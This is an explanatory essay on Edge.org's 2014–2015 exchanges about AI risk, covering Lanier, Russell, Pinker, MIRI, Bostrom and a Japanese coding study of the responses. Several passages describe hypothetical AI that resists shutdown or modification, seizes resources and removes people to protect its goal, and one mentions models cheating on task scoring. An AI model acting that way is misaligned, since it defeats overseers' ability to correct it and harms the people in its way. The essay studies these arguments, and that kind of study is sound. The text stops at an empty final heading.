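# Edge.org and the spread of AI risk arguments among scientists and intellectuals, 2014–2015

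## What was Edge, and how had AI risk reached it by late 2014?

Edge.org is a website where scientists, philosophers and writers publish short essays for one another and the general public. The New York literary agent John Brockman started it in the late 1990s and runs it through a nonprofit, the Edge Foundation. In the winter of 2014–2015, Edge held two large exchanges about artificial intelligence. The first began on 14 November 2014 with *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) criticised how famous people were talking about AI as a threat to humanity. Eighteen Edge contributors replied. Two months later, Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) gathered 186 responses.

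Both exchanges took up AI risk, the possibility that highly capable AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Small groups had worried about this for years, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argued early for research on the problem. During 2014 the worry spread to newspapers, television, and well-known physicists and entrepreneurs. Edge is a good place to study that spread because most of its contributors worked on something other than AI.

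### From the Reality Club to the website

Edge grew out of a failed art project. In 1971 the artist James Lee Byars planned to lock the hundred most brilliant people in the world in a room and have them ask each other the questions they were asking themselves. He phoned all hundred, and seventy hung up. Brockman, a friend of Byars, revived the plan in a looser form with the Reality Club, a discussion group that met from 1981 to 1996 in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts, investment banks and living rooms. Members presented their work and expected to be challenged, in a tone Edge describes as "rigorous and sometimes impolite". Edge says the club went online in 1996, though other accounts give 1997. The site kept the name "Reality Club" as the heading for written replies to a featured piece.

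In a 1991 essay and a 1995 book, Brockman called the people he was bringing together the "third culture", a nod to C. P. Snow's "two cultures" of science and the humanities. He meant scientists and other empirical thinkers who write for the public themselves and so take over the role literary intellectuals used to play. On this view, a cosmologist or a child psychologist has as good a claim as anyone to speak about the big questions of the day, and in 2014 AI became one of those questions.

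Contributors came by invitation. Brockman said his test was whether someone's creative work had enlarged people's idea of what a human being is, which did not require expertise in the subject under discussion. By 2019 the site listed more than 900 contributors, 80 per cent of them men, according to BuzzFeed News.

Edge used two main formats, and the AI debates took place in both. In a feature, one person gave a talk or wrote an essay, and Brockman then asked others to respond. Lanier's feature was typical. He visited Brockman in San Francisco and talked for an hour without interruption. Edge posted the text and a video, and Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words "on, but not limited to," what Lanier had said. Respondents did not have to address the speaker's argument, and people with nothing to add could stay silent, so the replies are poor evidence of what scientists in general believed.

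The Annual Question, which ran from 1998 to 2018, was a bigger operation. Starting in late summer each year, Brockman worked out a question with three old associates he called "The Council": Stewart Brand of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* and the historian of science George Dyson. They collected some early answers from people who could "set a high bar", showed these to a wider group, and kept inviting more people for months. The answers went online in mid-January and later became a book. Later respondents could therefore see earlier answers, which Brockman intended because he wanted a conversation. This is a drawback for anyone counting opinions, since the answers were not independent of one another.

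### The agent and his authors

Brockman worked mainly as a literary agent, and many Edge contributors were his clients. In *Epstein and the moral rot of US public intellectuals*, the science writer Philip Ball recalls him as the agent who turned scientists into literary stars with huge advances in the 1990s. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik answered the 2015 question and wrote a newspaper column about it, in which she told readers that Brockman represented her.

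Authors reached readers well beyond the specialist journals, appeared alongside Nobel laureates, and took part in a yearly event that newspapers in several countries covered. Brockman got a meeting place for his clients and potential clients, as well as a book each year. The books earned the foundation about $1.48 million between 2005 and 2017, by BuzzFeed News' count. This doesn't make the essays insincere, but a commercial interest in lively disagreement among well-known people was part of Edge's design, and Brockman's contacts as an agent had a considerable influence on who took part.

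### Who paid for it

In 2019 BuzzFeed News reviewed the foundation's tax filings for 2001 to 2017 and found that foundations associated with the financier Jeffrey Epstein had given $638,000 of the almost $857,000 that Edge received in donations, or about three quarters. The writer Evgeny Morozov, a former client of Brockman, had reported the same connection. Epstein's giving stopped from 2006 to 2008, while he was under investigation for sex offences against underage girls, and resumed in 2009 after his conviction. His last recorded gift was $30,000 in 2015. He died in custody in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges.

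Epstein's share of Edge's funding falls to roughly 27 per cent if book contracts are counted along with donations. The book income would have covered the website and other running costs, about $1.27 million over the period, but not also the $706,000 that Edge spent on travel, conferences and meetings. So Epstein's gifts mainly supported Edge's social events, above all the yearly "billionaires' dinner" that Brockman held during the TED conference. Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin and Epstein attended the 2011 dinner. The last dinner took place in March 2015, shortly after the AI exchanges. The exchanges were short texts on a web page, and Edge could probably have run them without Epstein's money.

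Later disclosures have added detail without changing the figures. Scientific American's *Why did Jeffrey Epstein cultivate famous scientists?*, published in January 2026 after the US Department of Justice began releasing its Epstein files, repeats the $638,000 figure and calls Epstein Edge's major funder. Brockman and his organisation did not respond to the magazine's questions. Jessica Kutz, writing for The 19th in 2026, reported a 2018 email exchange about a gathering Brockman was planning in Connecticut, connected with a book of essays on AI. Epstein told him to drop the two women on the guest list. Brockman defended inviting them, saying that no publisher would now buy such a book "with essays by 25 men and no women", and wondered whether Epstein should stay away himself. The exchange is evidence that a donor tried to influence who spoke about AI at an Edge event, three years after the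 debates of 2014–2015. None of these reports links Epstein to the choice of AI as a topic in those years, or to what contributors wrote about it.

Edge still exists, though it does very little. According to Nautilus' *Edge.org* page, Brockman announced that the 2018 question, "What is the last question?", would be the final one. A book of essays, *Possible Minds: Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI*, followed in 2019. Psybertron's blog post *The Edge of Scandal* describes a handful of conversations in 2020 and 2021 as the last real activity, though Edge released a podcast episode with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in February 2022 (Edge, 2022). In January 2026 the site was online with its archive and a current copyright line.

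### AI on Edge before 2014

Brockman traces the group's interest in AI to its first meetings, which he places in 1980, a year before the club's usual founding date. Two charter members, Pamela McCorduck, who wrote *Machines Who Think*, and the novelist Isaac Asimov, had written or edited books on the subject. In 2000 Edge published Lanier's "One Half a Manifesto", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied with "One Half of an Argument". George Dyson's essay "Turing's Cathedral" followed in 2004. When Lanier sat down with Brockman in November 2014, he had been arguing about machine intelligence on Edge for fourteen years, and regular readers knew him as a critic.

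Alarm about technology was not new to this circle either. Introducing Lanier's talk, Brockman called the topic "hardly new territory" and pointed to earlier warnings in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 *Wired* article by Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, and *Our Final Hour*, by the cosmologist Martin Rees. Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together. The new element in 2014 was an argument about AI in particular, set out so that people could examine each step. The prompt for the 2015 question reflects this change, contrasting the 1980s debates over whether a computer could "really" think or be conscious with a newer discussion of how people should deal with existing systems and what more powerful ones might do.

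### The argument in Bostrom's book

The argument came from Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and founding director of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, whose book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* appeared in 2014. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence would not necessarily have goals that humans approve of. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and their own survival, because these are useful for nearly any purpose. Even a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal would therefore have reason to take resources that people need and to prevent anyone from switching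 it off, and it might well succeed because it would outperform people at nearly everything. The remedy would be to give the machine the right goals before it becomes that capable. Researchers call this the problem of value alignment, and Bostrom calls one form of it "value loading".

The argument doesn't assume that the machine will be malicious or conscious, or that it will arrive by a particular date. But it depends on every step, and a critic can reject any of them. They can deny that anyone will build such a machine, hold that great intelligence tends to bring better values, or doubt that useful AI systems will have "final goals" in the sense the argument requires.

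Much of this was lost as the argument spread. Cade Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, summarizes Musk's version as the claim that machines smarter than humans could turn against us. Lanier's summary of what he was hearing in late 2014 is similar: a respected expert fears that the machines will become smart, take over and destroy us. "Turning against us" suggests hostility, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require, and a reader who saw only the short version could reasonably have taken it for a film plot.

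### From spring 2014 to January 2015

The order of events limits what Edge can have caused.

- Spring 2014: the physicist Stephen Hawking publishes a newspaper article on the risks of AI with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.
- 21 June 2014: CNBC runs "Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and fearing the machine", the news report that Brockman later cited as the occasion for Lanier's talk.
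- 2 August 2014: Musk recommends *Superintelligence* on Twitter and calls AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".
- Autumn 2014: Musk warns about AI again in remarks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).
- 12 November 2014: *The New York Times* puts John Markoff's article on weapons that choose their own targets on its front page.
- 14 November 2014: Edge publishes Lanier's talk, and the replies follow.
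- 19 November 2014: Mark Zuckerberg has Musk to dinner in Palo Alto, where Facebook executives and AI researchers try and fail to talk him out of his fears.
- Early December 2014: Hawking tells the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".
- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded the year before, holds a conference in Puerto Rico and organises an open letter on AI.
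- Mid-January 2015: Edge publishes the answers to its Annual Question. The Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was printing a selection by 16 January.

Edge joined the discussion of AI risk late. Hawking and Musk had been in the news on the subject for months by the time Lanier spoke, and Brockman said that their comments and Bostrom's book had put the topic "back on the table". People were also arguing about it outside Edge that same week, as at the Palo Alto dinner. Metz credits Bostrom's book, rather than any website, with an "outsize" effect on the discussion.

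It is unclear when Brockman and the Council settled on AI for the 2015 question. The Council usually began its work in late summer, which in 2014 would have been just after Musk's tweet, but Brockman had twice thrown out months of preparation at the last minute for a better idea. Edge's published prompt quotes Hawking's December remark and mentions the Lanier exchange, so Brockman finished the wording in December at the earliest. Since 186 responses were online by the middle of January, many contributors had probably drafted theirs before FLI's letter came out. The letter and the Edge answers seem to have come from the same few months and partly from the same people. Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, three of the four people who wrote the spring newspaper article, all answered Edge's question.

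## What did the November 2014 exchange on "The Myth of AI" argue?

Lanier argued that people use "AI" to mean both a set of techniques, such as face recognition and machine translation, and a story in which computers become a new form of life, surpass us and take over. He liked the techniques and had worked on some of them as chief scientist of a company that Google bought. He called the story a mythology and blamed it, rather than the algorithms, for the harm he saw. He thought the technologists who looked forward to the takeover had accepted the same myth as Hawking and Musk, who dreaded it.

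### Lanier's case against the mythology

Lanier returned to the comparison with religion throughout the talk. He described technically minded people who reject traditional religion and then rebuild parts of it. In his account, the "singularity", or superintelligence, is their end of days, a threshold after which a supremely powerful being runs the world. His political point was that people who believed they were serving a deity have often been serving its priests, and that the owners of the largest computers are in the priests' position.

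Lanier listed several kinds of damage. The most familiar is the "AI winter", a period when funding dries up because researchers have promised too much. Startups fail and careers end, depending largely on when people entered the field. Lanier said this complaint was common and did not claim it as his own.

Lanier also argued that people tend to accept a recommendation engine's advice on what to watch or whom to date because they have nothing to compare it with. He said Netflix's recommendations distracted customers from how few films it had available for streaming. A recommendation engine learns from people's choices, but if earlier recommendations have shaped those choices, the data partly reflect the engine's own influence. To separate measurement from manipulation, a company would have to observe people whom no such system had influenced. Lanier expected such systems to produce "a rise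 of nonsense" more than a rise of evil.

Translation was Lanier's main economic example. For three decades researchers tried to write a compact algorithm that could translate with little more than two dictionaries. They failed, and in the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results by matching phrases against a huge collection of human translations. Because slang and current events keep changing, translation services have to gather new examples every day from millions of translators, and they do this without telling or paying them. Lanier contrasted the translators with makers of buggy whips, whose product nobody needed once cars arrived. The services still need translators' work, but presenting the software as a freestanding intelligence hides that work, and translators' incomes fall. He didn't accept free online services as compensation, because a person who falls ill needs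 savings and property.

Lanier had a related complaint about neuroscience. He thought the computer world had encouraged people to claim an understanding of the brain that nobody has. He said that even with rapid progress, people can't predict when they will reach a goal if they don't know how far away it is.

Lanier's arguments could all be right whether or not a superintelligence would be dangerous. Translators can go unpaid even if future machines pose a real danger, and a belief that resembles a religious one can still be true. Lanier himself considered humanlike machines likely by around 2100 in a *Vanity Fair* article published the same month as the talk, according to Utopia or Dystopia, a blog that discussed the talk two weeks later. He objected mostly to how the story was affecting people in the meantime.

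### The drone thought experiment

Lanier addressed the fear of extinction directly with a thought experiment in which someone works out how to 3-D print a small, cheap drone that can fly around and kill people. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists print so many drones that nobody can find and stop them all. In the other, a self-directed AI program takes over 3-D printers and does the same thing. Lanier thought it hardly matters which of these happens, because the danger comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. Society would have to keep killer drones from spreading in either case, and he accused the technology world of losing itself in fantasies about AI to avoid that political problem.

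Lanier's argument is good for the case he describes. Restricting a cheap and deadly device protects people from everyone who might use it, and a government that regulated only AI would miss the teenagers. But Lanier assumes that both operators do equal harm, which is the point in dispute. His AI also has to take over the printers first, and a program that could do that could presumably find other machines to use once people had secured the printers. Bostrom worries about an operator that finds its own actuators, perhaps including people it persuades or pays, and no list of banned devices would cover all of those. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, made a similar point in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, published on 18 November 2014. He compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not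 their intelligence.

The algorithm can matter even if the actuator stays the same. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later explained why in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Private owners hold at least a hundred million Kalashnikov rifles, he said, but each rifle needs a person to carry it. Putting a million into the field would take another ten million people to feed, train, transport and protect the soldiers. Weapons that find their own targets remove that limit. Lanier could still reply, as he did in the talk, that no existing algorithm was good enough to run the drones. That was a fair description of 2014, but the objection holds only until better algorithms exist.

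### The respondents

Of the eighteen respondents Edge listed, only Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had made their careers in AI research. Lee Smolin, Lawrence Krauss and Neal Gershenfeld were physicists, George Church and Stuart Kauffman were biologists, Pinker and Robert Provine were psychologists, and Sendhil Mullainathan was an economist. George Dyson, Pamela McCorduck, Kevin Kelly and Michael Shermer wrote about science and technology. The remaining four were the former Microsoft chief technology officer Nathan Myhrvold, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, the software designer Kai Krause, and the musician and investor D.A. Wallach.

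Muehlhauser suspected that some of them hadn't yet had time to read *Superintelligence*. He also allowed that they might be answering arguments they had heard from other people. He could show that a reply didn't address Bostrom's argument, but the version it addressed may well have been the one most of the public knew.

### The objections and MIRI's answers

Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He described intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which is different from wanting something. He argued that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, and that an engineer who builds an intelligent machine has no reason to reproduce their motives. The introduction to his *Possible Minds* essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of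 Ideas*, quotes the passage again.

MIRI answered that Pinker had just stated the orthogonality thesis, the first step of Bostrom's argument. Nobody at MIRI expected a machine to crave power. Muehlhauser gave the example of a superhuman AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It could calculate more digits with more computers, so it has reason to turn all available resources into computers. People might switch it off or build a rival, so it also has reason to get rid of them. Muehlhauser claimed that the same logic applies to almost any goal.

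The pi example depends on an unlimited goal. A program that had to produce only the first thousand digits would seem to gain little from conquering anything. Muehlhauser referred readers with that objection to chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*. Still, Pinker's reply rebuts only the film version, not the argument about means.

Smolin was puzzled that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only "a prediction based on Moore's law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Muehlhauser replied that neither MIRI nor Bostrom argued this way. He said that only some areas of computing had improved exponentially, and that most parts of AI had no good measure of progress to extrapolate from. He therefore gave very wide ranges for when human-level AI might arrive.

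Muehlhauser pointed to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists to show that MIRI was not an outlier. Their median answers gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. He and Bostrom put more weight on later years than the scientists did. These estimates are now of historical interest, and forecasts in 2026 still range from a few years to several decades. Muehlhauser argued for starting early because he thought the safety problem was difficult enough to require several decades of preparation.

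Kelly asked what an AI would gain by reprogramming itself so that outsiders couldn't alter it. If people rewrite the pi program to play chess, the world will end up with fewer digits of pi, so a program that plans ahead to maximise those digits has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Muehlhauser added an exception for an agent that trusts someone else to make the change better than it could, but he didn't expect a superintelligence to see humans that way.

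Kelly also wrote, in a passage on his website The Technium, that AI was "an engineering problem". As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and if one did, people would change the algorithm. Muehlhauser countered with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading algorithms nearly bankrupted it before any human could react. The example refutes Kelly's claim about AI decisions so far, but not his remedy, since people can correct trading software afterwards. His remedy fails only if a system can stop people from correcting it, so whether it works depends on his earlier question about unalterable programs.

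Brooks had set out his position three days before Lanier's talk appeared, in an essay that Robohub published as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He told readers to relax, because machines with intentions of their own, benevolent or malevolent, were much further away than recent progress suggested. *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (Wei, 2014) quotes him as saying that a successfully malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools, and enough understanding of people to outwit them. He expected this to take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries".

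In January 2015, MIRI replied to Brooks separately in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It praised him for dispelling myths about the state of the art, but complained that people in the public debate were judging the issue by their associations with the word "AI". Someone who spends the day testing edge-detection algorithms, for example, could easily mistake Bostrom for a technophobe worried about evil robots. Unlike his talk of malevolence, Brooks's list of requirements is relevant to Bostrom's argument, because a machine that couldn't understand or outwit people would be much easier to control.

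McCorduck came closest to agreeing with Bostrom. She thought the benefits of smarter machines were real and the perils "just as real", and she endorsed his description of the work as the essential task of the century. Muehlhauser ended his post with her paragraph, the one he agreed with most. But her examples were more immediate than Bostrom's: machines that look after frail elderly people or decide whom to kill on a battlefield. She expected ethicists, jurists, computer scientists and others to work out provisional answers and revise them, and mentioned panels that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had held over the previous five years. Bostrom, by contrast, worries that people may not get a chance to revise a mistake.

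### Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell's reply appeared after Muehlhauser's post. He is a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He took his title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 called the hope of getting power from atoms "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that the decisive idea may come within hours of an expert calling something impossible, not centuries later as Brooks suggested.

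One famous case can't show how often experts are wrong in this way, and Szilard didn't demonstrate the necessary fission reaction until March 1939. Russell used the story to show that confident dismissals are weak evidence, not to prove AI dangerous. He said that a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal risk was enough to justify concern. He agreed with Smolin and Pinker that many of the arguments in circulation were bad, including crude uses of Moore's law and stories about machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil. But he thought many contributors had answered those and ignored the better arguments of Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

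Russell's own argument starts from AI researchers' aim of building systems that make good decisions. A decision is "good" in this sense if it is expected to score highly on a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes and that a human designer presumably supplies. The designer may leave out something people care about. If the objective depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables, where *k* is smaller than *n*, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so does not lower its score and may raise it slightly.

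For example, a self-driving car has to cover 60 km, and its software may choose any constant speed up to 200 km/h. Its only objective is to minimise the journey time. The trip takes an hour at 60 km/h, 36 minutes at 100 km/h and 18 minutes at 200 km/h. Every increase in speed shortens the trip, so the software picks 200. The last 10 km/h saves less than a minute, but the software would choose it even if it greatly raised the chance of a crash, because safety isn't in its objective.

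Suppose the designer adds a danger penalty of 0.0018*v*², measured in minutes of delay that a passenger would accept to avoid the risk. The total is 18 + 72 = 90 at 200 km/h and 36 + 18 = 54 at 100 km/h. The second total is the lowest possible, so the software now chooses 100 km/h. This fixes the one omission the designer noticed. If the objective still leaves out noise or the safety of cyclists, the software will make those worse whenever doing so saves time.

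The word "often" in Russell's claim matters because optimisation pushes on an omitted variable only if changing it helps with the stated objective, so some omissions are harmless. In the discussion around *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post that takes up Russell's claim, one participant asked why an objective wouldn't include every variable. Another answered that nobody can yet express everything people care about in mathematics or code.

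Russell wanted the AI field to change its own goal from building intelligence as such to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He thought AI researchers should treat value alignment as part of their subject, as fusion researchers treat containment. He considered regulating basic research infeasible and misdirected.

### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Pinker and Russell resumed their disagreement on the Future of Life Institute podcast of 15 June 2020. Pinker still rejected the idea that intelligence brings a will to dominate, and Russell said he knew of no serious thinker who held it. They also agreed that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals.

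Pinker now also addressed instrumental convergence, denying that an intelligent system must protect itself. He pointed out that an iPhone does nothing to stop its owner dropping it into a toilet and that a bee dies when it stings. Neither example weakens the thesis much. A phone doesn't plan, and a bee's death serves the colony, so its survival gives way to a more important goal. But the phone example suggests that people can avoid the risk by building tools for specific problems instead of systems that pursue general goals by any means, an idea Pinker returned to later in the conversation.

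Pinker mainly criticised the scenario in which a machine does damage by pursuing a single goal, such as trying to cure cancer by giving people tumours to experiment on, an example from Russell's book. He said that even a car has more than one goal. Its designers want it to get from A to B quickly, but they also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He argued that only a foolish engineer would give an untested system one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure, and that a system that ignored every side effect wouldn't deserve to be called intelligent.

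Russell called the contrast between one goal and many "a complete red herring". Any list of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will leave something out. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, he said, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Even an objective with a thousand terms might omit a million others. In the car example, brakes correspond to the danger penalty, since they deal with a problem that engineers already know about.

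Pinker trusted testing, but Russell doubted it would be enough. Russell said Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed an error in the circuitry. Testing a superhuman system would be harder, he argued, because the testers would have to foresee how it might act on the whole world. Russell also recalled an exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had said that only extremely stupid people would deploy a powerful system worldwide with the wrong objective. Russell asked about Facebook's optimisation for clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped optimising for clicks years before because it was the wrong objective.

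The Facebook story partly supports both Russell and Pinker. A large company deployed a bad objective, as Russell feared, then noticed and replaced it, as Pinker would expect. The story leaves open whether people could still correct a system capable enough to resist. Pinker doubted that such a system would exist, because the complexity that makes failures hard to predict would also make superintelligence hard to achieve. He worried more that talk of extinction would draw talent away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

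Russell didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings, followed by either a technical solution or strong restrictions on further development. But he thought people would find that solution only if they discussed the possible failures openly, as nuclear engineers do with reactor designs. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, though he admitted the unsolved problem that such a machine might learn to change people's preferences instead of satisfying them.

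## What did scientists say when Edge asked about thinking machines in 2015?

In January 2015 Edge published answers from about 190 people to its Annual Question, "What do you think about machines that think?" That was ten times as many people as had replied to Lanier. Brockman began the prompt with the case for alarm. He linked "Superintelligence" to Bostrom and "existential risks" to Rees's *Our Final Hour*, and repeated Hawking's December warning. The prompt gave contributors who had never heard of Bostrom his name and conclusion, but not his argument.

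The rest of Brockman's prompt raised subjects other than AI risk. He asked whether AIs would expect civil rights, whether they would have feelings, and what kind of government they would choose for us. He also told contributors to leave out science fiction and films. An essay on robot consciousness answered the question as well as one on extinction, so a contributor who didn't mention AI risk hadn't necessarily rejected it.

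The 186 responses totaled about 131,500 words, or roughly 700 words each, which is enough to make a claim and give an example but hardly enough to critique a book in detail. Brockman usually showed early answers to later invitees, but Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*, says contributors did not see the other responses before submitting. If that was true of everyone, the answers were more independent than Edge's usual method would suggest.

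Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained that many senior intellectuals had not heard of the recent work on superintelligence and tended to turn any complex new idea into a familiar cliché. He wrote that machines were still very bad at thinking outside narrow domains, and that nobody knew how long they would take to overtake people. He expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be quicker than the step from 2015's machines to human-level AI. He thought the control problem might be easy to solve, but he wanted mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and perhaps philosophers to start on it straight away.

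### Counting the answers

The fullest count of opinions came from Japan, where Kumon and Hagi (2016) studied the essays for the research institute NIRA in *AIをどう見るか* ("How to view AI"). They did so because they thought Japan was watching the debate without taking part. They assigned 192 authors to fields: 23 AI specialists, 76 natural scientists, 68 people in the humanities and social sciences, 14 technology executives or critics, and 38 others, such as journalists and artists. These add up to 219 because authors with more than one field count once in each. The percentages are based on 219.

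Members of the team divided up the essays, coded each one on four axes, and settled the codes over several meetings.

| Axis | Results |
|---|---|
| Kind of AI the author pictured | Narrow 26%, human-level 37%, superhuman 15%, other 23% |
| Will it come? | Yes 56%, neutral 16%, no 17%, other 11% |
| Effect on society | Optimistic 35%, neutral 24%, pessimistic 13%, remainder 28% |
| What people should do | Press ahead 34%, be cautious 31%, resist or other 35% |

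Not all of the 56 per cent who answered "yes" expected human-level AI. The coders recorded whether each author expected the kind of AI he or she had in mind, and many were thinking of tools that already existed. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, and Rodney Brooks both count as "yes" on this basis.

Caution was more common among authors who pictured more powerful machines, reaching 44 per cent among those who pictured superhuman AI, compared with 31 per cent overall. But only about 33 of the 219 entries pictured superhuman AI, so the difference amounts to four or five entries. Authors who pictured narrow AI or human-level AI were most often optimistic (42 and 39 per cent respectively), while those who pictured superhuman AI were most often neutral (38 per cent).

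Few authors shared the same combination of views. The most common, that narrow AI is coming, will do good and deserves support, appeared in only 19 entries. The six most common combinations together covered 59 entries, or 27 per cent. A principal component analysis, a method for finding the factors behind most of the variation, suggested that authors differed mainly in how they judged AI's effects and what they wanted done. Kumon and Hagi had expected the main division to be over the kind of AI authors pictured.

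AI specialists and technology executives pictured stronger AI than other contributors did and were more positive about it, even though contributors who pictured powerful machines generally favoured more caution. Kumon and Hagi suggest that people whose business depends on AI have high hopes for it. Specialists may also have known more about what the machines could do, and the coding can't separate the two explanations. Five contributors connected with FLI (Jaan Tallinn, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Bostrom and Rees) were neutral or pessimistic about AI's effects and favoured caution or resistance. They were in the minority, but Kumon and Hagi warn against settling the matter by majority when a mistake could be irreversible.

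The numbers depend heavily on the judgement of the coders, who did not check their codes with the essayists and inferred positions from context when an essay did not address a point. They counted John Mather, a Nobel laureate in physics, among the optimists who want to press ahead. Yet in his answer on Edge he doubted that we would all like the results and didn't know who could keep "the genie under control". They also counted Omohundro as an optimist, although he warned that self-improving systems would resist being turned off and would seek money and computing power. He thought careful design could prevent harm, so the code is partly right, but it leaves out most of what worried him.

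Large "other" categories add to the uncertainty. Freeman Dyson, for instance, replied that thinking machines did not exist and were unlikely to in the foreseeable future, and that if he was wrong, his thoughts were irrelevant. Answers like his contain no view on what society should do. Because Brockman chose whom to invite, the percentages describe his circle rather than scientists in general. Nobody had asked the same people beforehand, so the study can't show whether the prompt, Bostrom's book or anything else changed their minds.

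Computer scientists and software engineers were divided as well. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a blog post of November 2015, gives excerpts from 32 of their essays. The four writers who argue most plainly in these excerpts that advanced AI could be catastrophic all had ties to MIRI. Russell, Omohundro and Tallinn were advisers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was on its staff. The roboticist Joshua Bongard comes close to their view, writing that machines told to survive, reproduce and improve would probably leave humans only a short time to study them. At least five others, including Brooks, play down the idea of a sudden takeover.

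### The case for concern

Tegmark (2015), FLI's president, devotes much of *Let's Get Prepared!* to dismissing eight bad arguments. The first is scaremongering by journalists who routinely illustrate articles about AI with pictures of armed robots. The others are common replies to people who worry about AI: superhuman machines are impossible, they won't come in our lifetime, machines can't control humans, machines don't have goals, AI isn't malevolent, humans deserve to be replaced, and the people who worry don't understand computers.

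Several of Tegmark's rebuttals bear directly on Bostrom's argument. He points out that a brain is an arrangement of quarks and electrons, and that no law of physics forbids a more intelligent arrangement. He adds that humans control tigers by being smarter than they are. He agrees that AI isn't malevolent but argues that it could still harm us, as people who build a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating the ants. These analogies explain the argument well and briefly, but they don't show that a machine's goals will clash with ours.

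Two of Tegmark's rebuttals are weaker because they rely on the AI researchers at FLI's conference. He reports that most of them put the chance of human-level AI in our lifetime above 50 per cent, and that they laughed at the claim that people who worry about AI don't understand computers. Researchers who accept an invitation to discuss AI's future may well take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do. Tegmark's reply about goals has held up better, since developers now sell AI "agents" that work towards an assigned goal for hours, choosing the intermediate steps themselves.

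In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) went further into why the goals might go wrong. He started from David Hume's observation that statements about what is don't by themselves yield statements about what ought to be. He concluded that a mind's beliefs don't fix its preferences, which is known as the orthogonality thesis. If one mind prefers a galaxy of happy, varied civilisations to a galaxy of paperclips, someone could in principle build another that is just as well informed and prefers the paperclips.

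He then imagines developers who train an AI on pictures of happy, smiling people. At first it makes real people smile, and every test looks encouraging. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. The early tests had not distinguished between happiness and the shape of a smile, because the AI did not yet have the power to produce one without the other.

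Yudkowsky would agree that an AI clever enough to do this would know that nobody wanted it, but on his view an AI can know what people want without wanting it too. Hume's point doesn't settle whether training can reliably produce both the knowledge and the desire, which is an engineering question. Russell was more hopeful in his answer on Edge, noting that people have written down and filmed a vast amount about what they do and what they think of it. Companies have since trained language models on much of that writing, and the models can describe human values in detail, but how firmly those values guide the models' behavior is less certain.

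Yudkowsky also said that the AI of 2015 was too weak to display most of the problems he foresaw, so nobody could test a solution. Researchers now test language models for some of these problems, such as cheating on a task's scoring instead of doing the task, but they still can't test a system far more capable than its makers.

Harris (2015), a neuroscientist and writer, argued in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* that superhuman AI looked increasingly likely, because brains prove that matter can be generally intelligent and people will keep improving computers unless something destroys humanity first. He had recently attended a conference where, as he recalls in the talk *Artificial Intelligence*, people spoke of alarming progress within five to ten years. Chatbots that could write essays and working computer code arrived within that period.

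Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, thought the disagreement was mostly about timing. Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, said that few people doubted where the technology was heading, but that the cautious expected it to take centuries rather than decades. He mentioned a computer that might spread through the internet with goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes", but gave no reason to expect such goals. Most of the essay concerns the billions of years ahead, in which he expected machine minds to succeed biological ones. He mainly describes this change, whereas Bostrom wants to prevent a bad version of it. Rees also underrated the dispute, since several other contributors rejected the argument for reasons unrelated to timing.

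### The case against

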